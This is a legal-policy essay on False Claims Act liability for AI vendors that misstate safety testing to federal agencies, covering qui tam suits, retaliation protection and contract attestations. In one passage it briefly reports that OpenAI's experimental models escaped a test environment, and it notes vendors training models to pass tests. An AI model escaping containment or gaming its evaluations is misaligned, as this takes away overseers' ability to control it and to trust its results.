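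The best evidence that whistleblower suits change behaviour comes from Medicare. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied several successful suits, each about a particular kind of overbilling. He compared Medicare's spending on the disputed care with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other kinds of care on which spending had followed a similar trend before the suit. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further overbilling.

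That ratio probably doesn't carry over to AI. Leder-Luis chose suits that had succeeded. Medicare also pays by billing code, so when a hospital stops overbilling, the drop is visible in the data. An AI vendor deterred from lying would run a test it might otherwise have skipped, which wouldn't show up in any agency's spending. And Medicare is a dominant customer for many hospitals, while a large AI developer may earn little from federal agencies. The study does support the weaker conclusion that companies pay attention when insiders can sue.

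The choice of lawyer seems to matter too. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, David Freeman Engstrom's study of about 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011, found that law firms with more experience of such suits tended to do better. This may be because experienced firms choose stronger cases. A firm that turns away weak cases will want more evidence from an AI researcher than a worrying test result.

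### From a skipped test to a complaint

Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical vendor knows that nobody ran the Fencepost test on the July update. Her knowledge is the best evidence in the case, but a complaint based on it alone would not survive a motion to dismiss. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 9(b) requires anyone alleging fraud to give particulars, in practice who misstated what, to whom and when. Courts apply the rule to both the claim for payment and the misconduct behind it.

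In *Gentry v. Encompass*, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against a rehabilitation hospital because the relator had not adequately alleged either falsity or the submission of a false claim, according to Health Law Weekly's *Fifth Circuit Tosses Whistleblower Action Against IRF* (2025). JD Supra's *Heightened Standards and Procedural Bars*, a review of decisions from 2025, reports that courts more broadly are requiring relators to tie misconduct to specific false claims. Some courts require at least one sample claim, while others accept a detailed account of the scheme and good reason to infer that claims were submitted.

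An engineer on a testing team rarely sees invoices, so she may struggle to show that the vendor billed the government. This is easier with a subscription, because a vendor that bills every month almost certainly billed in the month in question, and public spending records may confirm that the agency was a customer. If a reseller sent the bills, she would have to connect the vendor's statement to the reseller's invoices.

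An engineer may have more trouble getting the vendor's proposal. Without it, she can show that the vendor skipped a test but not that it told the government it had run the test. The engineer best placed to sue may be one who helped the sales team answer the agency's technical questions, since she would know what the vendor promised, when, and to which officials.

A relator must also avoid the public disclosure bar. Under section 3730(e)(4), a court must generally dismiss her suit if substantially the same allegations have already appeared in the news media, in a federal report, audit, hearing or investigation, or in a federal case in which the government is a party. The suit can continue if the government opposes dismissal or the relator is an "original source". She is an original source if she told the government before the public disclosure, or if she has independent knowledge that materially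 adds to it and gave that knowledge to the government before suing.

The public disclosure bar matters here because so many disputes over AI safety take place in public. After Fortune reported the Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, a critic who knew only what the article said could not have based a qui tam suit on it. An OpenAI employee with messages showing what managers believed about the disputed safeguards might have added enough to bring one, if the dispute also involved a false claim for federal money. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is not a federal proceeding, but news coverage of it can trigger the bar.

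A researcher who goes to a journalist before she goes to the government can therefore damage her case. The Justice Department may prevent dismissal by objecting to it. According to the law firm Eimer Stahl, the department instructed its lawyers to consider doing so in a 2026 memorandum, but that memorandum concerns benefits fraud, a different kind of case.

Most AI developers also require their staff to sign confidentiality agreements. Courts are generally reluctant to let a company use such an agreement to keep evidence of fraud from the government, but an employee who takes too much may lose that protection. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment for breach of contract against a relator who had copied about 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. The court did not decide whether to recognise an exception for relators, but said that anyone who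 relied on one would have to justify why removing the documents was reasonably necessary to the claim.

The logs that prove a test was skipped may fill a few pages, and the engineer could plausibly justify copying those. Taking the model's weights or a complete collection of working jailbreaks would be much harder to justify. Under the Act, she gives the evidence to the Justice Department under seal, so she has little need to send it to a newspaper or an outside safety group, and a court would be less likely to excuse her if she did.

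### The retaliation remedy

Section 3730(h) protects an employee, contractor or agent whose employer dismisses, demotes, suspends, threatens or harasses her because of lawful acts to further a False Claims Act suit or "other efforts to stop" violations of the Act. The remedy includes reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for special damages, including legal fees. She has three years to sue. The claim belongs to her, not the government, so she can win it without filing a qui tam suit.

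A recent case about clinical trials shows how easily a safety whistleblower can fall outside this protection. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Her duties included quality assurance. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were departing from the trial protocol and breaking regulations, and recommended pausing enrolment. She then contacted the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia dismissed her the same day for not being a "good fit".

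Jackson sued for retaliation and lost, although she was dismissed on the day she complained to a federal regulator. In *United States ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Willett (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit on 13 November that an employee must plausibly allege protected activity, an employer that knew of it, and a dismissal caused by it. The trial court had found the first two missing, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed. According to Reiss (2026), in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld*, Jackson failed to allege activity related to fraud or to show that Ventavia knew of any.

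AI safety researchers tend to complain much as Jackson did. An engineer might warn her manager, "We shipped the July update without the Fencepost test, and claimants' data could leak." She is much more likely to have protection if she adds, "We told the agency that we test every release, and we are still billing it", because she is then objecting to a deception connected with payment as well as a safety risk. But she can add this only if she knows what the proposal said.

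Her job may count against her as well. Courts have often required clearer notice of suspected fraud from employees whose ordinary duties include reporting problems. A company that hires people to find flaws in its models gets alarming messages from them every week, so it can say that it treated hers as routine. She would be wise to mention the government contract and to use the word "fraud" if that is what she means.

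California's SB 53 covers part of the gap. It protects certain employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They need not show that anyone deceived a federal agency. A skipped test for leaks of benefit records would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk, so an employee who reported it might have no protection under either law.

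### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the company's experimental models escaped a test environment. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

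OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers disputed this in a four-page letter and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang was told she was dismissed for having access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni said the researchers were dismissed for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's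 Astra model to the press, and said their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

This is not a False Claims Act case, and neither side mentions a claim for federal money. Even if the researchers' version is right, section 3730(h) would probably not protect them. Their letter was about keeping advanced models open to monitoring and giving outside auditors access. Those are important safety concerns, but raising them is not by itself an attempt to stop a fraud on the government.

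A few more facts could change the answer. OpenAI sells to federal agencies and had publicly described its monitoring of Astra as universal. If a researcher had warned managers that this description was untrue and that sales staff were repeating it to a federal customer, the warning could have been protected activity. Talking to METR in order to stop such a misstatement might also count, although METR is a private organisation, so telling it does not inform the government.

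OpenAI's explanation would then become its defence. The Act does not prevent a company from dismissing a whistleblower for an unrelated breach of policy, so the court would have to decide which reason was the real one. Access logs, messages between managers, and the treatment of other employees who broke the same rules would be relevant. In Wang's case, the parties would probably also dispute whether she still had permission to open the mailbox, because the Act protects only "lawful acts".

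Such litigation could force a company to give the reasons it has kept private. It would also take years, during which the employee may struggle to find comparable work in a small industry. Even double back pay may look inadequate to a colleague deciding whether to send a similar warning.

### The constitutional challenge

A relator sues in the name of the United States although no official selected her. Defendants argue that this violates Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the President, requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how officers of the United States are appointed. In their view, suing over an injury to the public is executive work, and Congress cannot assign it to someone the President did not choose and cannot dismiss.

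Defenders of qui tam suits answer that early Congresses passed many laws allowing them, and that Congress has assigned the relator a share of the government's claim. The Supreme Court accepted the assignment theory in 2000 as a basis for relators' standing to sue, but left the Article II question open. Justice Thomas returned to that question in a 2023 dissent, writing that qui tam suits are in a "constitutional twilight zone" (Seyfarth, 2026). Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the issue in an appropriate case.

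A federal judge in Florida accepted part of the argument in 2024. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and related companies of sending Medicare false diagnosis codes. The judge dismissed her suit, ruling that as a relator she was an officer who had not been properly appointed. It was the only decision to strike down the qui tam provisions, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

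The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed it on 1 September 2026. Under Supreme Court precedent, an officer must hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority. The panel held that relators do not hold a continuing position, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) sets out its reasons. A relator's role lasts only as long as her own case. She is paid at most once, and only if the case succeeds, and no second relator can take over her suit. The court distinguished the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* because a successor could have continued that official's investigation, which a permanent public appropriation funded.

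This reasoning let the panel avoid the harder question of whether the executive keeps enough control over relators, although Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) notes that "control" came up throughout the hearing. The panel sent the case back for the trial judge to decide the arguments based on the President's executive power and duty to enforce the law. The same judge had already described the relator's role as core executive power, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), so another ruling against Zafirov is quite possible.

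The table gives the main challenges and the most recent step that these law firms report in each.

| Court | Case | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit | *Zafirov* | Rejected the appointments argument and returned the other two to the trial court |
| Third Circuit | *Penelow v. Janssen* | Heard the appeal from the $1.6 billion judgment in March 2026, then referred it to mediation |
| Fifth Circuit | *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas* | Received briefs on the constitutional issue and had not ruled by September 2026 |
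| Sixth Circuit | *Murphy v. TriHealth* | Refused an early appeal in January 2026 because its own precedent upholds qui tam suits |
| Supreme Court | *Streck v. Eli Lilly* | Declined in May 2026 to take up the issue |

The Fifth Circuit currently looks the most likely to break with the other circuits. Its full court upheld the qui tam provisions in 2001, and that ruling binds its three-judge panels, but two of its judges have since urged their colleagues to reconsider. One of them, Judge Ho, wrote in *Gentry* that relators are "neither appointed by, nor accountable to, the President" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Fifth Circuit Judge Questions Constitutionality of the FCA’s Qui Tam Provision*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) has filed a brief in *Taylor* asking the court to strike the provisions down, and the Justice Department has joined the case to defend them.

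If the challengers eventually won, the Department could still sue AI vendors itself. Insiders could still send it evidence, but without the prospect of a share of the recovery, and nobody could continue a case that the Department had declined. Retaliation claims would probably survive, because an employee who brings one is suing over her own injury. If a relator files against an AI vendor now, her complaint could still be under seal when the Supreme Court decides whether she was entitled to file it.

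### The power to end a relator's suit

The Department can end a relator's case, which is its best answer to the complaint about control. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government may have a suit dismissed over the relator's objection even if it declined to intervene at the start, as long as it intervenes later. Courts should grant the request in all but exceptional cases if the government gives a reasonable argument that the burdens of the litigation outweigh its benefits.

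Besides her retaliation claim, Jackson had alleged that Pfizer's submissions to regulators contained fabricated or manipulated data and that the government relied on them in buying the vaccine. The government first declined to join her suit, then intervened to dismiss it. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy, and would burden federal agencies with discovery. In upholding the dismissal, Willett wrote that a relator may bring the suit "but the claims remain the Government's to control".

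An AI vendor accused of faking safety tests could ask the Department to make similar arguments. Discovery might require an agency to explain how it chose and uses a model, which would be especially unwelcome to the Pentagon or an intelligence service. The Department could also decide that a trial would disrupt a programme that depended on the vendor. A court would probably accept either reason, even if the relator had good evidence.

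The Department has begun to use this power more often. LexBlog reports that Brenna Jenny, who oversees the Department's civil fraud work, said it moved to dismiss 25 qui tam suits in 2025, compared with a recent average of six dismissals a year. She described the power as essential to keeping the Department's authority over relators' suits. Twenty-five suits is equivalent to about 2 percent of a year's filings, so most relators still have little reason to expect the Department to seek dismissal. Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the 1986 amendments, is nevertheless concerned that the Department is too aggressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grassley Asks DOJ to Explain Unwanted False Claims Act Suits* (2026).

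The Department revised its internal manual in September 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, its lawyers must now consider seeking dismissal whenever they decline a case, and must keep reconsidering as the case proceeds. A second revision restores a policy that informal agency guidance cannot create legal obligations by itself. That could matter in AI cases, because much of the government's advice on testing AI is guidance. The policy should not help a vendor whose contract requires it to follow a particular document, because the obligation then comes from the contract.

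### Priorities and politics

The administration reorganised its fraud enforcement in 2026. Kip Randall, another lawyer on the Husch Blackwell podcast, describes a new National Fraud Enforcement Division, which absorbed several units from the Criminal Division and took in a prosecutor from each U.S. Attorney's office. Its head, Colin McDonald, issued five priorities in August, the first of which includes fraud in government procurement. The division expected to have about 500 lawyers and staff by the end of that month.

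The units Randall lists mainly handled criminal matters, while the Civil Division continues to run False Claims Act policy. But he expects closer coordination, so a civil investigation could lead to criminal charges sooner. An AI executive who signed a false test report might then face prosecution, in addition to the damages the company owes. LexBlog (2026) reports that other reforms, announced in May, speed up the review of whistleblowers' complaints about state-administered benefit programmes. A complaint about AI testing would ordinarily not qualify for the faster review.

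Randall also says that McDonald takes referrals directly from the White House. This adds to an existing worry that the government could use AI certifications to punish companies for political reasons. The Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, which the Department created in 2025, provides a model. It uses the Act against contractors and grant recipients that certified they follow anti-discrimination law but whose diversity programmes allegedly violate it. LexBlog reports that Jenny has said the initiative will examine hiring, promotion and pay.

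The initiative produced its first settlement on this theory in 2026, according to Gibson Dunn. This was evidently the $17.1 million agreement with a technology company in April. The Department applied a contested view of what the law forbids to a certification and obtained a large payment without a trial.

The Justice Department could attempt something similar with AI. Federal policy already directs agencies to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and to treat some related requirements as material. The GSA AI clause also allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content". If a vendor certified that its model follows the neutrality principles and an official disliked the model's answers about immigration or climate change, the Department could open an investigation, demand documents and testimony, and suggest that the certification was false.

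The usual reply is that a court would still require every element of the claim, and this is a strong reply when the case is based only on the model's opinions. Whether an answer is ideological is largely a matter of judgement, and a vendor that sincerely considered its model neutral would lack scienter. The government would also have to show that the alleged bias mattered to the agency, which may have bought the model for a task such as summarising maintenance records, and that the agency lost money because of the bias.

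The reply is less reassuring to a company that cannot wait for a court to rule. An investigation can last for years before a judge considers any element of the claim, and a vendor with important federal contracts may prefer to settle. A vendor that believes a neutrality requirement is unlawful would do better to refuse to sign the certification than to sign it and disregard the requirement. The government has argued that a false certification is fraud whether or not the underlying rule is valid, according to the headline of PubKGroup's *Government Argues that False Certifications are Fraud Regardless of Validity of Rule*.

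The elements also don't protect a vendor that made a false statement but attracted attention for another reason. An official who resented a company's politics would get further by checking whether it ran the red-team tests listed in its system card than by arguing about the tone of its chatbot. If it never ran them, the case could be sound despite the official's improper motive. Officials could also favour a vendor by asking a court to dismiss an engineer's suit against it. The court would probably agree without deciding whether the vendor had lied.

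## Whether liability would discourage testing and disclosure

A vendor that fears a False Claims Act suit can protect itself by running the tests it promised and reporting what it finds. Cheaper options include having lawyers oversee the tests to keep the results confidential, running fewer tests, making vaguer promises, reporting incidents late or in little detail, and no longer selling to the government. These five responses have different causes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others, though critics of liability tend to call them all a chilling effect.

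### Testing through lawyers

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to get legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared because of expected litigation. A company that wants to keep a technical report out of court may therefore have its law firm hire the technicians.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods examined how this practice affects investigations of network breaches. They held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same interviews, reports that the participants included 28 lawyers, 20 incident investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry. The researchers coded the breach lawyers' answers to 24 questions and sent participants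 a summary of the findings to check.

About half of the 23 breach lawyers routinely told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Many lawyers blamed recent court decisions, especially a 2020 ruling that the investigators' report on a breach at the bank Capital One was not protected from disclosure. One lawyer said that about three quarters of investigations produced a written report before that ruling, and that at most a quarter did afterward.

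When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing, because a client that received nine and adopted three would look negligent after the next breach.

Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report if the client's security had been good. If AI developers behaved the same way, the incident reports an agency saw would come disproportionately from developers with little to hide.

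Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Woods and colleagues add that participants had an interest in not blaming their own profession for bad outcomes. Even so, lawyers and investigators both described a decline in written reports, though they disagreed about whether the practice did any harm. The study is weaker evidence about the False Claims Act, because these lawyers mainly feared private lawsuits after a breach, and nobody asked them about AI. The practice has continued since the interviews. *Cyber Incident Response*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider hiring investigators through a three-party agreement with counsel to help preserve privilege.

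An AI vendor would find it harder to withhold routine safety tests in litigation than an investigation of an incident. Courts have mostly refused to let companies withhold security work done before a breach. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, a court said they were normal business functions, even though Premera had put its lawyers in charge of them. A red-team exercise before each release closely resembles those audits.

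AI vendors could use an exception. In a case about the restaurant chain Arby's, a court protected communications with a consultant whose only task was to help a lawyer judge whether the company met a payment-card security standard. A vendor's lawyer could similarly hire red-teamers to advise on whether a model meets the terms of a federal contract. But privilege protects communications, not the underlying facts, so the vendor would still have to answer if a plaintiff asked whether it had tested a particular update.

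An agency can avoid much of the problem by requiring the vendor to deliver the test log under the contract. For incidents, Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the material produced by incident investigations, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and in exchange requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. This would suit False Claims Act cases fairly well, because a plaintiff needs to know which model was running, what it did and when the company found out, but usually doesn't need the investigators' recommended fixes.

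### Fewer tests

A vendor that runs a test and fails it knows something that could make its next invoice fraudulent. If it never runs the test, it can say it did not know. The Act limits this defense by treating deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, but how much that affects a vendor's decision to test depends on the probabilities and amounts of money involved and on what the vendor promised.

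Suppose the vendor with the benefits assistant had promised only a result: that the assistant resists more than 99 percent of attempts to extract claimants' data. In June its engineers warn managers that the July update may have weakened the filter. They estimate a 20 percent chance that the assistant no longer meets the promise. The Fencepost test costs $50,000, and repairing a release that fails would cost $500,000. The expected cost of testing, including any repair, is therefore $50,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $150,000.

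Suppose the vendor skips the test, its promise turns out to be false, and the assistant is therefore worth 10 percent less than the $10 million the agency pays for the rest of the year. Treble damages would be $3 million, excluding penalties. Suppose also that there is a one-in-two chance that someone brings a case and proves everything else.

| What counts as knowledge, and what the vendor promised | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of skipping |
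|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge counts; the vendor promised a result | $150,000 | $0 |
| Deliberate ignorance and recklessness also count; the vendor promised a result | $150,000 | 0.2 × 0.5 × $3 million = $300,000 |
| The vendor promised to run the test on every release | $150,000 | 0.5 × $3 million = $1.5 million |

If only actual knowledge counted, the vendor would save money by not testing. Under the Act as it stands, testing is cheaper only if the chance of a successful case is above 25 percent. That chance is hard to reach because most cases need an insider who is willing to sue. If the vendor promised to run the test, skipping it makes the promise false whatever the test would have found. A 5 percent chance of a successful case is then enough to make testing cheaper.

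Without the engineers' warning, the vendor's expected liability in the second row could fall back to zero, because after *SuperValu* a vendor is deliberately ignorant only if it was aware of a substantial risk. A manager who understands this has a reason to discourage engineers from raising doubts in writing. Discouraging written warnings may be a more realistic danger than giving up testing, because it costs nothing and leaves few traces.

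The example leaves out the vendor's main reason to test, which is that a leak would be expensive in other ways. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought this reason dominated. They recognised that a company might avoid security tests because a plaintiff could obtain the results, but considered the risk more theoretical than real. One lawyer thought it very unlikely that a given test would find the flaw that later caused a breach. But other interviewees worried that companies would test less or that testers would be less frank.

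One lawyer described a penetration test that went terribly, after which the lawyer told the testers not to produce a final report and to "just keep this in draft form". This evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits changes what companies write down about their tests more than it stops them from testing. But the evidence leaves out companies that decided against testing, since they had no reason to hire a lawyer to oversee a test.

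### Vaguer promises

A vendor's lawyers will prefer general promises to specific ones, which are easier to disprove. Federal procurement documents show companies asking for softer wording.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2024), a trade association of federal suppliers, commented on the government's 2023 proposal for reporting cyber incidents and asked for definitions that focus on "effort and intent, rather than efficacy". The proposal defined eradication as eliminating the causes of an incident, and the association wanted it to mean "reasonable efforts designed to eliminate" known causes. GSA made a similar change to its AI clause, replacing a duty to ensure truthful answers with a duty to use reasonable efforts.

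The final version of a form on which software companies attested to secure development practices required a weaker assurance than an earlier draft. In the draft, reproduced by the software security company Chainguard, the signer attested that all the requirements "are consistently maintained and satisfied". In the final version, the signer attested only "to the best of my knowledge", and one of the requirements became a "good-faith" effort. Federal News Network reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, applauded the changes.

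Fear of the False Claims Act was probably only one reason for these changes. Some of the softer wording is also more accurate. No company can promise that it has removed every cause of a breach, including those it never discovered, and no developer can promise that a language model will always be truthful. Vagueness is a problem when it concerns things the vendor fully controls, such as whether it ran a test.

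Agencies can resist vague answers from bidders because they write the solicitation. If an agency asks which tests bidders ran, on which version and with what result, a bidder that answers vaguely risks scoring lower than one that answers specifically. This works only if evaluators give credit for specific answers and at least one serious competitor is willing to give one.

### Late and thin incident reports

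The first account of an incident is often wrong, and the 2023 proposal's eight-hour deadline would have left contractors little time to check it. The proposal covered "potential" incidents as well as actual ones. Morrison Foerster notes that contractors would also have had to certify their compliance every year and with individual contract proposals.

The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2024) argued that contractors could face false claims liability for early reports that turned out to be incomplete. It asked for a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, and predicted that contractors would then be more forthcoming. The Coalition for Government Procurement predicted that some companies would report trivial events out of caution, while others would set their reporting threshold too high and report too little. Neither association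 offered data for its predictions. Both represent companies that would have to comply, so their comments are evidence of what contractors say they fear, not of what contractors would do.

The False Claims Act requires a knowing falsehood, so the fear of liability for honest errors is exaggerated. A company that reports "we believe about 400 records leaked and are still checking" has not told a knowing falsehood if the true number turns out to be 4,000. The cost of an investigation is a more reasonable worry, because the company may spend a great deal on lawyers before anyone accepts that its mistake was honest.

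There is better evidence that reports become less detailed. Most lawyers in the privilege study believed that giving documents to outsiders, including regulators, could weaken a later claim of confidentiality, so many preferred to answer specific questions orally. One regulator told Woods and colleagues that incidents now commonly had no written report and that asking for one was often not worthwhile. An agency that received only an oral account of an AI incident would have little to compare with the vendor's next certification.

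Industry has also asked for later deadlines. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, ADI Submit Comments on Updated Acquisition Regulations* describes a proposal to start a 24-hour clock when the company determines that an incident has occurred, and to require updates only when something material changes. This would reduce false alarms, but a company could delay the deadline by delaying its determination. A second limit, such as seven days from the first internal alert, would prevent that.

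GSA heard related complaints about its AI clause. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the system's trustworthiness or security. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, replied that modern systems change many times a day and that collecting and reporting every change was technically infeasible. The association is an interested party too, but its claim is broadly right. Fear of liability should encourage vendors to report the changes that the final clause does require them to report, because staying silent would breach the contract.

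### Leaving the federal market

The Coalition for Government Procurement wrote in 2024 that federal sales are a negligible part of the business of many commercial software developers, who may decide that compliance costs more than the sales are worth. The same association, renamed the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the AI clause could have a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. The Association for Competitive Technology expected companies to raise prices to cover the risk, and some to decline federal contracts altogether.

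GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The data analysis company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Other companies warned that they might have to seek government contracts outside GSA. A company that did so would avoid the clause but not the False Claims Act, which applies to invoices paid with federal money no matter which agency signed the contract.

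Many of the commenters' objections had little to do with fraud. They concerned who would own a model's outputs, undisclosed government tests for political bias, and duties that open-weight developers could not meet because they never see government data. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) asked for a phased timetable and relief for small businesses. Removing liability for false statements would not bring back any companies that left over these terms.

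The largest developers have so far shown little sign of leaving the federal market. OpenAI's new agreement with GSA was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, less than three weeks before the clause did and almost seven months after GSA circulated the first draft. A small company that threatens to leave is more likely to do so, because one investigation could cost it more than it earns from federal sales in a year.

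Resellers have the most specific complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that most contractors do not own or operate the models they supply, and that developers typically withhold some of the required information, such as whether a model has been configured to comply with foreign laws. It asked GSA to excuse a contractor if the developer refuses to cooperate, and to require only commercially reasonable efforts to obtain the information. The first request would be easier to accept if the contractor had to tell the agency what the developer refused to provide. The agency could then decide whether to buy the model anyway, and the contractor would not have to vouch for facts it cannot check.

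### When silence costs more

Other rules already penalize contractors that hide fraud they have found. Since 2008, federal acquisition rules have required contractors on larger contracts to give the agency's inspector general timely written notice when they have credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation connected with the contract. The government can also bar a company from future contracts if one of its senior people knowingly fails to make such a disclosure within three years of the final payment. The rules do not require the company to waive attorney-client privilege.

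A ban on new contracts could hurt a company that depends on federal work far more than the damages would, but it is a weaker threat to a developer that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere. The duty to disclose begins only when the company has credible evidence, so it discourages hiding a bad result but could make companies slightly more tempted not to look for one.

A company that reports a violation within 30 days of learning of it may also owe only double damages. Suppose the hypothetical vendor had promised to test every release, skipped the July test, and told the government at the end of the month, after submitting one false invoice for $1.67 million. With the same 10 percent loss, it would owe about $333,000 in double damages. If it instead kept quiet until December and had an even chance of losing a case, its expected damages would be $1.5 million.

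By December, the 30 days are long over because the release manager knew about the skipped test in July, so a vendor that discloses it may owe the full $3 million. If the vendor still expects a 50% chance of not being caught, the Act's formula gives it a reason to stay silent.

The Justice Department's cooperation credit policy can help here because it sets no such deadline. Its manual for government lawyers allows a smaller multiple of damages or lower penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose misconduct, help the investigation and fix the problem. The government must still recover its full loss and costs. Aero Turbine, the aircraft maintenance company that reported its own cybersecurity violations, received this credit. But under the manual, disclosing what the law already requires does not count as cooperation. Read strictly, this means a contractor under the mandatory duty gets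 credit only for going beyond that duty, and it can't know in advance how much the credit will be worth.

### The secure-software attestation

The government has already tried making software companies sign statements about safety work. From 2022, its policy let agencies use certain software only if the producer attested that it followed secure development practices. In the final version of the form, included in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signer attested that the company "presently makes consistent use" of listed practices, such as separating the systems it uses to build software, requiring multi-factor authentication, and running automated checks for vulnerabilities before each release.

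The practices came from a longer NIST framework. Most were ongoing activities that the company controlled, and none was a promise that the software had no flaws. The attestation covered future versions of the product until the company told its customers otherwise, and the signer promised to notify every agency that had received the form if the company stopped following the practices. The form warned that wilfully false information could be a crime.

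An early draft of CISA's self-attestation form for secure software development required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. Industry argued that this would burden large vendors with many products, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*. The final version allowed the chief executive to delegate signing to an employee with authority to bind the company. It also exempted third-party components and narrowed the duty to notify, since a vendor may not know every agency that uses its software.

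A company that could not honestly sign the form could instead list the practices it did not follow, explain how it reduced the resulting risks, and submit a plan with dates for fixing them. The agency could then seek an extension or waiver and keep using the software. This option is perhaps the form's most useful feature for AI, because a vendor that can admit it falls short without losing the sale has less reason to lie.

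The requirement lasted until 23 January 2026, when Vought (2026) rescinded the policy in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and called its processes "unproven and burdensome". He argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and neglected insecure hardware. He gave no figures. Agencies may still use the form.

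Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that before this decision, the administration had already withdrawn a directive to write the attestation into federal acquisition rules. Not everyone in the industry shared Vought's view. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote for SAFECode, a software security industry group, that the attestation was not especially burdensome and that the group's main concern was that it covered too few of the NIST practices. CISA had estimated that the form would take three hours and 20 minutes to complete, but that estimate excludes the cost of adopting a practice the company lacked.

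Vought did not claim that the form had made companies test less or hide their results, so the repeal is poor evidence that liability has that effect. It does show that the government can stop requiring a signed safety statement for reasons unrelated to whether the statement worked. An agency that wants such a statement from an AI vendor now has to require it in its own contract.

### Wordings that keep liability and candour together

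For the benefits assistant, an agency could ask the vendor to sign a statement like this with each release:

> On 28 June we ran the Fencepost test on release 7.2. Fourteen of the 2,000 prompts succeeded. We attach the complete log. I asked the head of testing whether anyone had excluded or repeated any runs, and she said nobody had.

Each sentence in the vendor's statement describes an event and does not promise that the assistant is safe. A jailbreak that someone discovers in August therefore does not make the statement false, and the vendor gains nothing by avoiding the test. A vendor could still choose an easy test and truthfully report that its model passed. The agency therefore has to choose the test itself, or pay someone competent to do so, and replace it when vendors learn to train their models to pass it.

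The last sentence applies to the signing official. A named signer is useful mainly because she has a personal reason to ask questions before she signs. If she attests only to the best of her knowledge, her colleagues can protect the company by telling her nothing. If she has to describe whom she asked and what they answered, she would be making a false statement if she signed without asking. The head of the product team would probably be a better choice than the chief executive, who is less involved in the tests and would sign whatever the lawyers prepared.

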